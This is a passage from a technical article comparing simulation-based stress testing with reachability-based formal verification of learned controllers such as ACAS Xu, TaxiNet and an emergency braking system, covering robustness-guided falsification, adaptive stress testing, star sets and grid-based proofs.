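# Stress testing and formal verification compared on the same learned controllers

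## Two ways to check a learned controller

A learned controller is a neural network that chooses control actions, such as an aircraft's turn rate, a steering angle or a braking force, from measurements or images. It learns its behaviour through training, often by imitating examples or, in a reinforcement-learning policy, from rewards earned in practice runs. It has no written rules for an inspector to check line by line. Engineers have two main ways to check whether such a controller is safe. Falsification searches through simulation for a concrete run that ends in failure. Reachability analysis computes the set of all states the system can reach and checks whether any of them counts as a failure. Researchers have tried both on several of the same controllers, so we can compare how much each method misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

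The controller and the physical system form a closed loop. The controller receives a reading of the current situation and issues a command, the vehicle moves, and the controller receives a new reading. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one step of this loop as x′ = D(x, C(P(x, e))). Here x is the state, a few numbers such as position and speed. The camera P turns the state and the surroundings e into an image, and the controller C turns the image into a command. The dynamics D, which are the vehicle's laws of motion, then give the next state x′.

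Four groups of controllers recur in this work. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally a very large lookup table. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a proposed compression that shrinks the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, which issue one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. TaxiNet keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. A network estimates from a wing camera how far the plane has drifted from the centreline and which way it points, and a simple formula converts the two estimates into steering. The emergency braking system estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel camera frame and sets the brakes 20 times a second. The remaining controllers are reinforcement-learning policies for small standard tasks, such as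 following another car at a safe distance or docking a vehicle, which research groups share as test cases.

### Why single outputs are not enough

Much of the early work on ACAS Xu checked open-loop properties, which concern a single execution of a network. One of them requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran point out that a proof of such a property doesn't account for how the aircraft responds to the command, or for how the advisory may change later in the encounter. If a network alternated between commanding left and right turns every second, each output would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would fly more or less straight into the intruder.

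For networks that take images, the usual open-loop check is local robustness, which requires that pixel changes below a given size move the output by no more than a given amount. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, reject this as a test of closed-loop safety because it also considers only one image at a time. Errors within the permitted amount can push the vehicle the same way at every step. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make the more general point that a policy can be robust at each step and still become unsafe as small errors compound.

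The decision that causes a crash may also come many steps before it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. The car's state is harmless in itself, but no safe action is left. A check of the last command before impact would find nothing wrong, because by then the network is braking as hard as it can.

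### The safety question

A precise version of the question needs six ingredients: the states in which the system may start, the dynamics, the controller, the disturbances, the unsafe set (the states that count as failure) and a time horizon. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, combine them as follows. From a state s, one time step of length δ leads to

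s′ = s + (F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)) + ε)·δ

where F describes how the system moves on its own, u is the controller and B fixes how its command enters the motion. The sensor h produces the controller's input from the state and from conditions ξ such as lighting and weather. The term ε stands for physical disturbances. Both ξ and ε may take any value in their permitted sets, and a fresh value at each step. If the controller reads the state directly, h drops out, which is the simpler case that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) treat in *Closing the Loop*.

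Now let R₀ be the set of permitted starting states, and let each Rₜ₊₁ contain every s′ that some state in Rₜ can lead to under some permitted ξ and ε. The system is safe up to horizon T if none of the sets R₀, R₁, …, R_T overlaps the unsafe set. (Both papers by Akinwande and colleagues also require the system to reach a goal. The comparison of search and proof mostly turns on the avoidance half.)

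In the braking system, for example, the state is the distance d to the obstacle, between 0 and 60 metres at the start, and the speed v, between 0 and 30 metres per second. With a braking command u between 0 and 1, each step of 0.05 seconds reduces d by 0.05·v and reduces v by 0.05·(2.53 + 5.40·u). The horizon is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, and the car must stop short of the obstacle.

These constants also make some starting states unsafe for any controller. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so at 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop, and no controller can keep it safe from a start at 50 metres. The same calculation rules out nearly a third of the starting rectangle. An "unsafe" result therefore applies to the whole loop and its starting states, and does not necessarily mean the network is at fault.

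### What each method can establish

A controller is safe only if every run stays out of the unsafe set. A single counterexample, meaning a starting state and a sequence of disturbances that lead into that set, is enough to disprove safety, but proving safety requires accounting for every run. The asymmetry between stress testing and formal verification comes from this difference.

A counterexample proves that the controller can fail, at least in the simulator used for the search, and anyone can replay the run to check it. A search that finds no counterexample may have missed failing runs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes falsification, the search for counterexamples, as effective for finding bugs but without any guarantee. Plain random sampling does support a statistical bound, since after n independent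 runs without a failure, the failure rate under the sampled conditions is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand clean runs are therefore still consistent with about three failures per thousand, which is a high rate for an aircraft, and the bound does not apply to conditions outside the sampled distribution.

Search can treat the system as a black box, running it without any knowledge of its internals. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* presents this as giving up formal guarantees to handle larger systems, since methods that analyse the internals have struggled with networks of the size used in practice.

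Reachability analysis, by contrast, can guarantee safety, but a failed proof does not show that a controller is unsafe. The exact sets Rₜ usually cannot be computed, and Kresse and colleagues recall that the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set, so safety is guaranteed. If they do overlap, the overlap may contain only states that the system can never reach. The controller may then be safe, and an apparent path to failure may be spurious, meaning that no real run follows it.

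Verifiers rarely treat the starting set as one piece. They lay a grid over the state space and judge each box of it, or cell, separately; the braking benchmark has 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A cell can receive one of three verdicts:

- Certified: a proof covers every run from every state in the cell.
- Falsified: a search has found at least one failing run that starts in the cell.
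- Inconclusive: neither a proof nor a failing run is at hand.

Classifying cells as safe, unsafe or inconclusive takes both methods. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies a proof procedure to TaxiNet that labels each cell either guaranteed safe or inconclusive. An inconclusive result can therefore reflect either a real failure or a defect in the analysis. Akinwande and colleagues search each braking cell for failures first and attempt a proof only where they find none. They mark a cell unsafe if the search finds a failure, though they note that it may also contain safe states. This keeps the certified region trustworthy but makes the safe region look smaller than it is.

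Comparing a method's verdict on a cell with the truth about that cell shows the possible errors. In the table, a cell counts as flagged if a search finds a failing run in it or a verifier fails to certify it.

| | Some run from the cell fails | No run from the cell fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| Not flagged | Missed failure | Correct clearance |

A missed failure is a cell from which some run fails, but for which the search found no failing run. A false alarm is a cell that the verifier cannot clear even though no run of the verified model fails from it. Both terms also apply to single states, but the counts then change. For example, a safe state inside a falsified cell is a false alarm when counting states but not an error when counting cells.

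In principle, each method can make only one kind of error. A search can miss failures, but it raises no false alarms because every failure it reports happened in an actual run. A verifier is sound if the sets it computes contain every reachable state, in which case it misses no failures but can still raise false alarms.

Both methods are slightly less reliable in practice. Simulation involves rounding, so Akinwande and colleagues recompute each failing run in higher-precision arithmetic before they accept it. A verifier can have bugs, which could put a certified cell in the "missed failure" box, the worst outcome. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VeRAPAk* (2026) addresses this risk by applying formal proof to part of a verifier's code.

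The table's columns are harder to fill in than its rows because they require knowing the truth. Open-loop verification has the same problem. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports that the field's annual competition uses majority voting when verifiers disagree over numerical tolerances, and treats a network as robust on a test case if no tool finds a valid counterexample. For closed loops, the truth about an inconclusive cell is known only once a stronger analysis decides it. If that analysis certifies the cell, the earlier verdict was a false alarm. If it finds a failing run, withholding the certificate was correct, and any earlier search of the cell missed a failure. Exact error counts therefore exist only for systems that someone has resolved completely or nearly so.

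### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The comparison in the table requires both methods to use the same network, dynamics, disturbance set, unsafe set, starting states and horizon. They should also have comparable computing budgets. Published studies seldom meet all of these conditions. Marzari and colleagues complain that verification methods for learned policies rely on different assumptions and definitions of correctness, and that multi-step verification has no standardised benchmarks.

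In the TaxiNet studies, for example, a failing run from one and a proof of safety from the other could both be correct, because the two used different models of the aircraft and different disturbances. Julian and colleagues searched for failures and Katz and colleagues sought a proof, both for a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second down the same runway in Washington State, with a controller that takes images of 8 by 16 pixels. The search ran in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator, while the proof covers a two-line model of the aircraft's motion. Julian and colleagues altered each pixel of the simulator's images by up to a fixed amount. Katz and colleagues allowed every image that a generative network, trained on X-Plane pictures, could produce for a given position. That network will mostly be unable to produce images with pixel noise, and shifting a centreline dash takes larger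 changes than small pixel noise allows.

The unsafe set can also differ between studies in ways that are easy to miss. Julian and colleagues count a run as failed when the aircraft is more than 10 metres from the centreline. In many of its experiments, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline inside 10 seconds and stay there. An aircraft that settles 3 metres from the centreline passes the first test but fails the second, so the two studies' failure counts can't be compared directly.

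Modelling assumptions need the same attention, but a mismatch does not always invalidate the inference. Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight. A real system faces much harsher conditions. If the networks fail under these favourable assumptions, that finding also holds for any wider set of conditions that includes them, whereas a proof of safety would not extend to harsher conditions.

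Shared benchmarks remove some of these differences. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition in which four reachability tools attempted 12 closed-loop problems with neural controllers, all on the same hardware. The dynamics still vary, however. One tool, immrax, cannot model a controller that holds its command constant between updates, so it analyses a version of each benchmark in which the network reacts continuously, and its proofs apply to a slightly different system under the same name. The competition also treats falsification as a separate category with its own report, *ARCH-COMP 2026* (2026), so search and proof do not yet have a common budget, even though the verifiers share a machine.

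That budget matters because more computing can reduce both kinds of error. More simulations can turn a missed failure into a falsified cell, and splitting a cell further can turn a false alarm into a certificate. A count of either error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the computing time and the hardware. Akinwande and colleagues compared their GPU-hours on the braking system with the earlier figure from Cai and colleagues, but noted that the earlier figure came from unspecified hardware.

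## How stress testing searches for failures

The simplest stress test is random simulation. An engineer writes a probability model of the disturbances, such as sensor noise, wind or the movements of other vehicles. A program draws a starting state and a sequence of disturbances from that model, runs the closed loop, records whether the run entered the unsafe set, and repeats. The method needs only a simulator, and the share of failing runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under the model.

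Finding rare failures by simulation can take a very large number of runs. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a four-way intersection with noisy readings of one other vehicle. When that vehicle entered from the same road as the car, they needed 707.2 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions, or about one in 690,000, even though they had chosen the noise level to keep failures reasonably frequent.

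Directed methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next one, but their goals differ. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) separates the tasks of finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how probable failure is. A method built for one of these tasks can do badly at the others.

### Steering by distance to failure

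A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a run came to failing, so most falsification tools guide the search with a number instead. They take a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time, and compute its robustness ρ, the margin by which a run meets the requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). For a simple limit, ρ is the distance to the limit. "Always" takes the smallest margin over a time window, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "not" flips the sign. If an aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, ρ is the smallest value of 10 − |d| during the run, where d is the offset in metres.

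*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a worked example with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, and the simulator interpolates between them over 50 seconds. Here ρ is 120 minus the top speed in those first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives ρ = +0.42, a near miss. Full throttle throughout gives ρ = −0.21, which is a counterexample. If the search recorded only pass or fail, the near miss would get the same result as a run in which the car never moved.

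Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem, in which the tool changes the inputs until ρ drops below zero. The nested minima and maxima give ρ kinks and local valleys, so the tools mostly use optimisers that need no derivatives, such as simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse input to escape a valley. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next input. Units also cause difficulty. If a requirement combines engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute with road speed in tens, one margin can mask the other.

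The yearly tool competition shows that the benefit is uneven. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes the same speed limit, in a version where the inputs may change only every five seconds. Uniform random sampling found no violation in ten trials of up to 1,500 runs each. Two tools guided by robustness, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, found none either, while CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, found one in all ten trials, after about 31 runs on average. On an engine speed limit, however, random sampling needed 19 runs on average, ARIsTEO 22 and ATheNA 83.

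### Adaptive stress testing

Minimising ρ leads towards the most severe failure, which may be very improbable. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that disturbances can almost always cause a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid it. Engineers learn little from such a case. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

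AST treats the search as a Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which a learner observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The controller under test is a fixed part of the simulated world, and the learner's actions are the disturbances. Julian and colleagues list four functions through which the learner operates the simulator as a black box:

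- Initialize(s) loads a state s.
- Step(s, a) applies the disturbance a for one time step and moves to the next state.
- IsTerminal(s) is true if the run is over.
- IsFailure(s) is true if s lies in the unsafe set.

Lee and colleagues use three functions, because their Step also returns the failure flag, the likelihood of the disturbance and the miss distance.

If p(a) is the likelihood of a disturbance and the disturbances at different steps are independent, the problem is to

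maximise p(a₀) · p(a₁) · … · p(aₜ₋₁), subject to IsFailure(sₜ).

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The reward is

| Situation | R(s, a) |
|---|---|
| s is a failure | 0 |
| the run continues | log p(a) |
| the run ends without a failure | −α − β · Dist(s) |

Dist(s) measures how far the run ended from failure. The constants α and β are very large, so any failing run should outscore any run that ends safely. Among safe runs, the one that came closer to failure scores higher, which guides the search before it finds a failure. Failing runs are ranked only by likelihood, so the severity of a crash does not affect the score. If no distance measure exists, a constant penalty also works, but the search is usually slower.

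This reward favours several small disturbances over one large disturbance with the same total effect. Suppose each disturbance follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so that log p(a) is a constant minus a²/2σ². A single push of 4σ then lowers the reward by 8, while four pushes of 1σ lower it by 2 in total. If both push the vehicle equally far in runs of the same length, the four small pushes are e⁶, or about 400, times as likely. AST is therefore well suited to finding the slow build-up of small errors that checks of single outputs miss.

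"Likely" means likely under the assumed distribution p. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested a car approaching a crosswalk and assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course. They acknowledge that real pedestrians may react to the car or fail to pay attention. If p is inaccurate, the search can rank the wrong failure as most likely.

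### Two ways to use the reward

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose root is the starting state and whose branches are disturbances. For each branch it keeps a visit count N(s, a) and an average Q(s, a) of the total reward that followed. Every iteration starts at the root and, at each node, takes the branch with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(log N(s) / N(s, a)),

where N(s) counts visits to the node and c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for branches with few visits, which keeps the search from settling too early. Disturbances are usually continuous, so a node could have endlessly many branches; the algorithm adds a new one only when the node has enough visits to justify it. From a new node the simulation continues with random disturbances to the end of the run, and the resulting reward updates Q along the whole path. A near miss raises the average of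 every disturbance that led to it, and later iterations take those branches more often.

Many simulators hide their state. For these, Lee and colleagues pass in a random seed instead of a disturbance. The seed fixes the simulator's random draw, so replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same state. They needed this method because the prototype aircraft collision avoidance system they tested came as compiled software.

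Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. Koren and colleagues' network takes the pedestrians' positions and velocities relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the simulator draws the next disturbance. Training raises the probability of disturbances that earned more reward than expected. Julian and colleagues tried deep Q-learning alongside tree search on the taxiing controller. This method instead trains a network to predict Q(s, a), by reducing the gap between each prediction and the sum of the immediate reward and the predicted value of the next state.

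With either kind of network, experience in one state changes the choices in similar states, while tree search has to learn each branch separately. In the crosswalk scenarios, deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than tree search did, with fewer calls to the simulator. Unlike the seed-based tree search, it needed the simulation state as an input.

### What the search returns

Tree search returns the best failing run it has found, while deep reinforcement learning returns a policy that produces failing runs, possibly from many starting states. Neither method maps the unsafe starting states or the different ways to fail.

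Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, measured how many failures such a policy misses. One of their test problems is a simulated lunar lander that can drift off its landing pad to either side. They first collected 1,000 reference failures by random sampling, which took 2 billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Then they trained an AST policy and counted a reference failure as covered if the policy produced a similar one. After training, 91 per cent of the policy's runs failed, but they covered only 3 per cent of the reference failures. On an F-16 autopilot meant to prevent collisions with the ground, coverage was 0.2 per cent. Both controllers were hand-written, but AST treats the controller as a black box, so it can miss failures in the same way when the controller is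 a neural network.

The objective explains much of this, since it rewards finding one best run and gives no credit for finding a second kind of failure. The most likely single run may not belong to the most likely kind of failure, because many slightly less likely runs of another kind can have a higher total probability.

### From one failure to many

Much of the newer work is on finding varied failures. Delecki and colleagues train a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, to generate sequences of disturbances. They simulate these sequences, retrain the model on those that came closest to failure, and repeat with a lower threshold for distance from failure until the sequences cause failures. With the same number of simulations as AST, their method covered 88 per cent of the lander's reference failures and 98 per cent of the F-16's. It assumes a fixed starting state.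 Wang and colleagues removed that restriction for the intersection, so one model can generate collisions for any initial positions and speeds of two cars on a given pair of approach roads.

Stress tests for robots now often target vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) combine a search for varied scenes with a low-compute model, fitted to earlier runs, that predicts where the robot will fail. Across four such networks, they found up to 29.7 per cent more failures than selected baselines. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes a search for varied environments that cause failures, followed by further training on the robot's own successful runs. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes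 a search for small changes in an object's shape that make a grasp or an insertion fail. These searches vary the scene or the object, whereas AST picks a disturbance at every time step.

Language models can also choose the test inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give one the names of the signals, the earlier inputs and their robustness scores, and ask it for the next input. On 14 of 21 competition requirements, it needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools to find a violation, and on six it typically found one on the first attempt. The names help because a language model can connect "throttle" with "speed" before any simulation has run. In the competition, another such tool, GLLMPro, found an input that broke the speed limit on its first run in all ten trials. On a requirement about staying in fourth gear, though, it averaged 161 runs, compared with 48 for random sampling.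 The benchmarks have been public for years, so the models may also have been trained on them.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies AST to ship systems, again to find the most probable failures. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses falsification while training a ship's controller, so the search helps improve the policy as well as test it.

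### What an empty search means

Suppose a run drawn at random from the disturbance model fails with probability p. It passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If the true failure probability were higher than that, n clean runs in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. This is where the 95 per cent bound of 3/n comes from.

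The intersection example shows that a small number of clean runs is weak evidence of safety. At one collision in 690,000 runs, a thousand runs would all pass with probability 99.9 per cent, and a million would all pass about 23 per cent of the time. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to that level would take about 2 million clean runs. For the competition's speed limit, the ten random trials amount to 15,000 clean runs if they used their full budgets, which gives an upper bound of one failure in 5,000. Yet full throttle was enough to produce a failure.

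The derivation assumes that the runs are independent and come from the distribution that defines p. Guided search breaks both assumptions because it chooses each run based on earlier ones and deliberately departs from the disturbance model. If 1 per cent of disturbance sequences cause failure, the chance that a thousand random runs would all miss them is about 1 in 23,000. But if the robustness score leads an optimiser to a local minimum where no failures occur, the optimiser could miss them every time, so a thousand runs without a failure would not support any bound on p.

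The failure rate in a guided search is also a poor estimate of p. The AST policy for the lunar lander failed in 91 per cent of its runs, while the actual failure probability was about 6 in 10 million. Importance sampling can correct for this by weighting each run by its likelihood under the disturbance model divided by its likelihood under the search. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adapts the search distribution to the current state to make the method workable for long runs. The weighted estimate still omits any failure region that the search never samples.

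Part-X, a tool in the falsification competition, divides the input space into parts, fits a statistical model to the robustness scores in each part, and uses the fitted model to compute 95 per cent confidence bounds on the share of inputs that fail. For a requirement about second gear, Khandait and colleagues report an upper bound of zero, although Part-X found failing inputs in all ten trials. Random sampling needed 74 runs on average to find a failing input, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of inputs fail. Such bounds depend on how well the fitted model predicts the score between sampled points, and here the prediction was evidently wrong.

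## How reachability analysis proves safety

Reachability analysis starts from a whole region of states, usually a box that gives each state variable a range, and computes limits that hold for every state inside, including those that sampling would miss. At each time step, the verifier bounds the commands that the network can issue anywhere in the box, and then bounds the states those commands can lead to. The next step starts from the resulting region.

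### Bounding the network

A typical controller network alternates between affine layers and activation functions. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs plus constants, z = Wx + b. An activation function then changes each sum separately. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses an input's upper limit where the weight is positive and its lower limit where the weight is negative. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This takes little more computation than running the network a few times, but the limits can be loose. For example, the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. If x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron ranges from 0 to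 1, so the method bounds y by 0 and 2, although the true maximum is 1. A value of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same x.

Linear bound propagation keeps that link by bounding each neuron between two linear functions of the network's input. Weighted sums of linear functions are linear, so affine layers lose nothing. A ReLU loses nothing either if its input keeps the same sign throughout the box. If the input can take both signs, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier uses

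α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the example, the two upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. The range of y is now correct, although the bound is still 1 at x = 0, where the network outputs 0. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) explains that leading network verifiers tune α by gradient methods and run the calculation on graphics processors.

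Exact analysis removes the remaining slack by splitting. For x ≥ 0 the network computes x, and for x ≤ 0 it computes −x. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way, so a verifier can in principle work through all the pieces. Star sets are a convenient way to store them. A star is a linear image of a polytope (a flat-sided region), written as

{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d},

where c is a centre, the columns of V are directions and the linear inequalities limit the coefficients α. The slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* list the operations that stars support exactly. An affine layer changes c to Wc + b and V to WV. Cutting the star with a half-space Gx ≤ g adds the inequality GVα ≤ g − Gc. A linear program, which is a standard and fast kind of optimisation, finds the largest or smallest value of any output.

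At an unstable neuron, the exact method cuts the star in two and sets the neuron to zero in the part where it is negative, so k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ stars. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* also describes a version that needs less computation because it covers each layer's output with a single star. The exact method also has the advantage of keeping the coefficients α the same through all the layers, which lets the verifier trace an unsafe output back to the inputs that cause it.

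In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using an open-loop property that holds for 42 of them. The simplest set they compared was the zonotope, a star whose coefficients range independently between −1 and 1.

| Set representation | Networks proved safe | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 seconds |
| Single star | 29 | 52 seconds |
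| Exact union of stars | 42 | 1,371 seconds |

The exact method also identified the three networks that violate the property. ReluVal, a tool that splits the input box and bounds each part using refined intervals, took 416 seconds to determine which of the 45 networks satisfy the property. This strategy, called branch and bound, computes quick bounds and splits only where they fail, so it can be faster than enumerating pieces.

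### From commands to states

Suppose a car in the braking benchmark is between 30 and 30.6 metres from the obstacle and travels at 12 to 12.3 metres per second, and the verifier has bounded the braking command between 0.4 and 0.6. After one step of 0.05 seconds, the distance is between 29.385 and 30 metres and the speed is between about 11.71 and 12.07 metres per second.

This new box contains states that the car cannot reach. To get to 29.385 metres, the car must have started the step at 12.3 metres per second, and a single step cannot slow it from that speed to below 12.01. The next step of the analysis must still include a car at 29.385 metres and 11.71 metres per second, and such unreachable states can build up over further steps.

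Nonlinear dynamics need another approximation. In TaxiNet, the heading changes with the tangent of the steering angle. The tangent increases throughout the relevant range of angles, so its values at the two ends of that range are its bounds. For less regular functions, verifiers use enclosures such as Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval added to cover the error.

Concrete analysis recomputes a region at every step. Symbolic analysis treats several steps as one function of the starting state, which preserves the links between variables and between steps. Cai and colleagues do this for the braking system by attaching the dynamics to the network as an extra layer and chaining copies of the combined network. Each copy makes the network larger and slower to analyse, and they stopped at three steps.

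### The grid method

A grid turns these one-step calculations into a proof about whole runs. Katz and colleagues apply it to TaxiNet as follows:

1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. For each cell c, use a network verifier to find the range of commands A_c that the controller can issue anywhere in it.
3. Pass the cell and its commands through the dynamics, and list every cell that the result overlaps. These are the successors f(c, A_c).
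4. Set F(c) = 1 for the cells in the unsafe set and F(c) = 0 for all others.
5. For every cell outside the unsafe set, compute F(c) = max F(c′) over its successors c′, and repeat until no value changes.

A value can only change from 0 to 1, so the procedure must end. At that point, a cell with F = 0 has only successors with F = 0, and the same holds for their successors, so no run from the cell ever enters the unsafe set. This certifies the cell with no time limit, whereas stopping after T rounds would give a proof only for T steps. The starting values matter because F = 1 everywhere also satisfies the equation but certifies no cells. The verifier must also either count the area outside the grid as unsafe or rule out runs that leave the grid, or the proof is incomplete.

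A cell with F = 1 is inconclusive. Suppose cell C has D as a successor, and D has an unsafe cell as a successor. Both C and D then get F = 1. But runs from C may enter only the left half of D, while only states in the right half go on to fail. In that case, no run follows the chain from C through D to the unsafe cell.

The main drawback is the number of cells required. A 128-by-128 grid, which has 16,384 cells, is enough for TaxiNet's two state variables. At the same resolution, a quadrotor with 12 state variables would need about 2 × 10²⁵ cells.

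The verifier can also use the same successor lists to work forward from the starting set. It marks the cells that overlap this set, then their successors, and so on. If the marked set stops changing from one step to the next, it contains every later state. Katz and colleagues use this method to check that the aircraft settles near the centreline.

On a fixed grid, forward and backward marking give the same safety result, because both check whether a chain of successors connects a starting cell to an unsafe one. Forward marking can skip cells the system never visits, while backward marking classifies every possible starting cell in a single pass.

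### Forward and backward without a grid

When a verifier computes sets directly, the direction of the analysis, forward or backward, affects its precision. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two backward sets for a target X. The may-reach set contains the states from which some permitted disturbances lead to X, and the must-reach set contains those from which all permitted disturbances do. To prove that a system avoids the unsafe states, the verifier over-approximates their may-reach set and checks that the over-approximation contains no starting state. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the verifier under-approximates the goal's must-reach set and checks that the under-approximation contains every starting state.

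Backward sets are harder to compute because the network that maps states to commands has no usable inverse. FABRIC therefore bounds the backward set with a box by finding the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the next state can lie in the target. It encodes the network and an enclosure of the dynamics as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program with some on-off variables, here mainly for the ReLUs. The first solve covers the whole operating domain, over which the enclosure is loose, so the algorithm then shrinks the domain to the resulting box and solves again. On a six-variable attitude-control benchmark, this refinement made the final set about 200 times smaller.

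Forward analysis tends to be tighter when the starting set is small and the controller draws neighbouring runs together, because the sets then shrink and some of the error disappears. The same runs spread apart when traced backwards. Over a long horizon, however, forward sets can grow, which loosens their enclosures. A few backward steps from a small unsafe set may then be more precise than the last few forward steps. Bak and Tran also work backwards on ACAS Xu, using quantised states.

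FABRIC splits the time horizon between forward and backward analysis. To verify avoidance, it checks that no forward set contains an unsafe state and that the last forward set does not overlap the backward sets. On a 50-step car benchmark with its largest controller, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to verify both avoidance and arrival at the goal. With 47 forward and 3 backward steps, FABRIC took 409 seconds for avoidance and 385 for arrival. FABRIC was slower on a simpler benchmark, where forward analysis took 2 to 3 seconds and FABRIC took 6 to 9 for avoidance alone. On attitude control, it took up to twice as long as forward analysis for the two properties combined.

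### Soundness and completeness

A sound verifier certifies only safe systems, and a complete one certifies every safe system, given enough time. A verifier can be both sound and complete for a single ReLU network because the network has finitely many linear pieces, each of which can be checked exactly. Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so known complete methods can take exponential time in the worst case.

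Reachability analysis usually loses completeness when it covers the controller and the system it controls together. Tran and colleagues' tool can analyze this closed loop exactly only when the dynamics are linear and in discrete time and the network is piecewise linear. Even then, the reachable set can split into as many as 2ᵏᵀ pieces if k neurons are unstable at each of T steps. Nonlinear dynamics bend flat-sided sets into curved ones, which a finite collection of stars generally cannot match exactly. The verifier therefore has to enclose the curved set in a larger one, which includes states the system cannot reach.

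Splitting reduces this excess but may never remove enough of it. If the true reachable set comes arbitrarily close to the unsafe set without touching it, an overlap can remain after any finite number of splits. The general reachability problem is also undecidable. Practical tools therefore stop at a limit on time or splitting depth and report an inconclusive result. This leaves them incomplete but keeps them sound, which a safety guarantee requires.

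### Adding a camera

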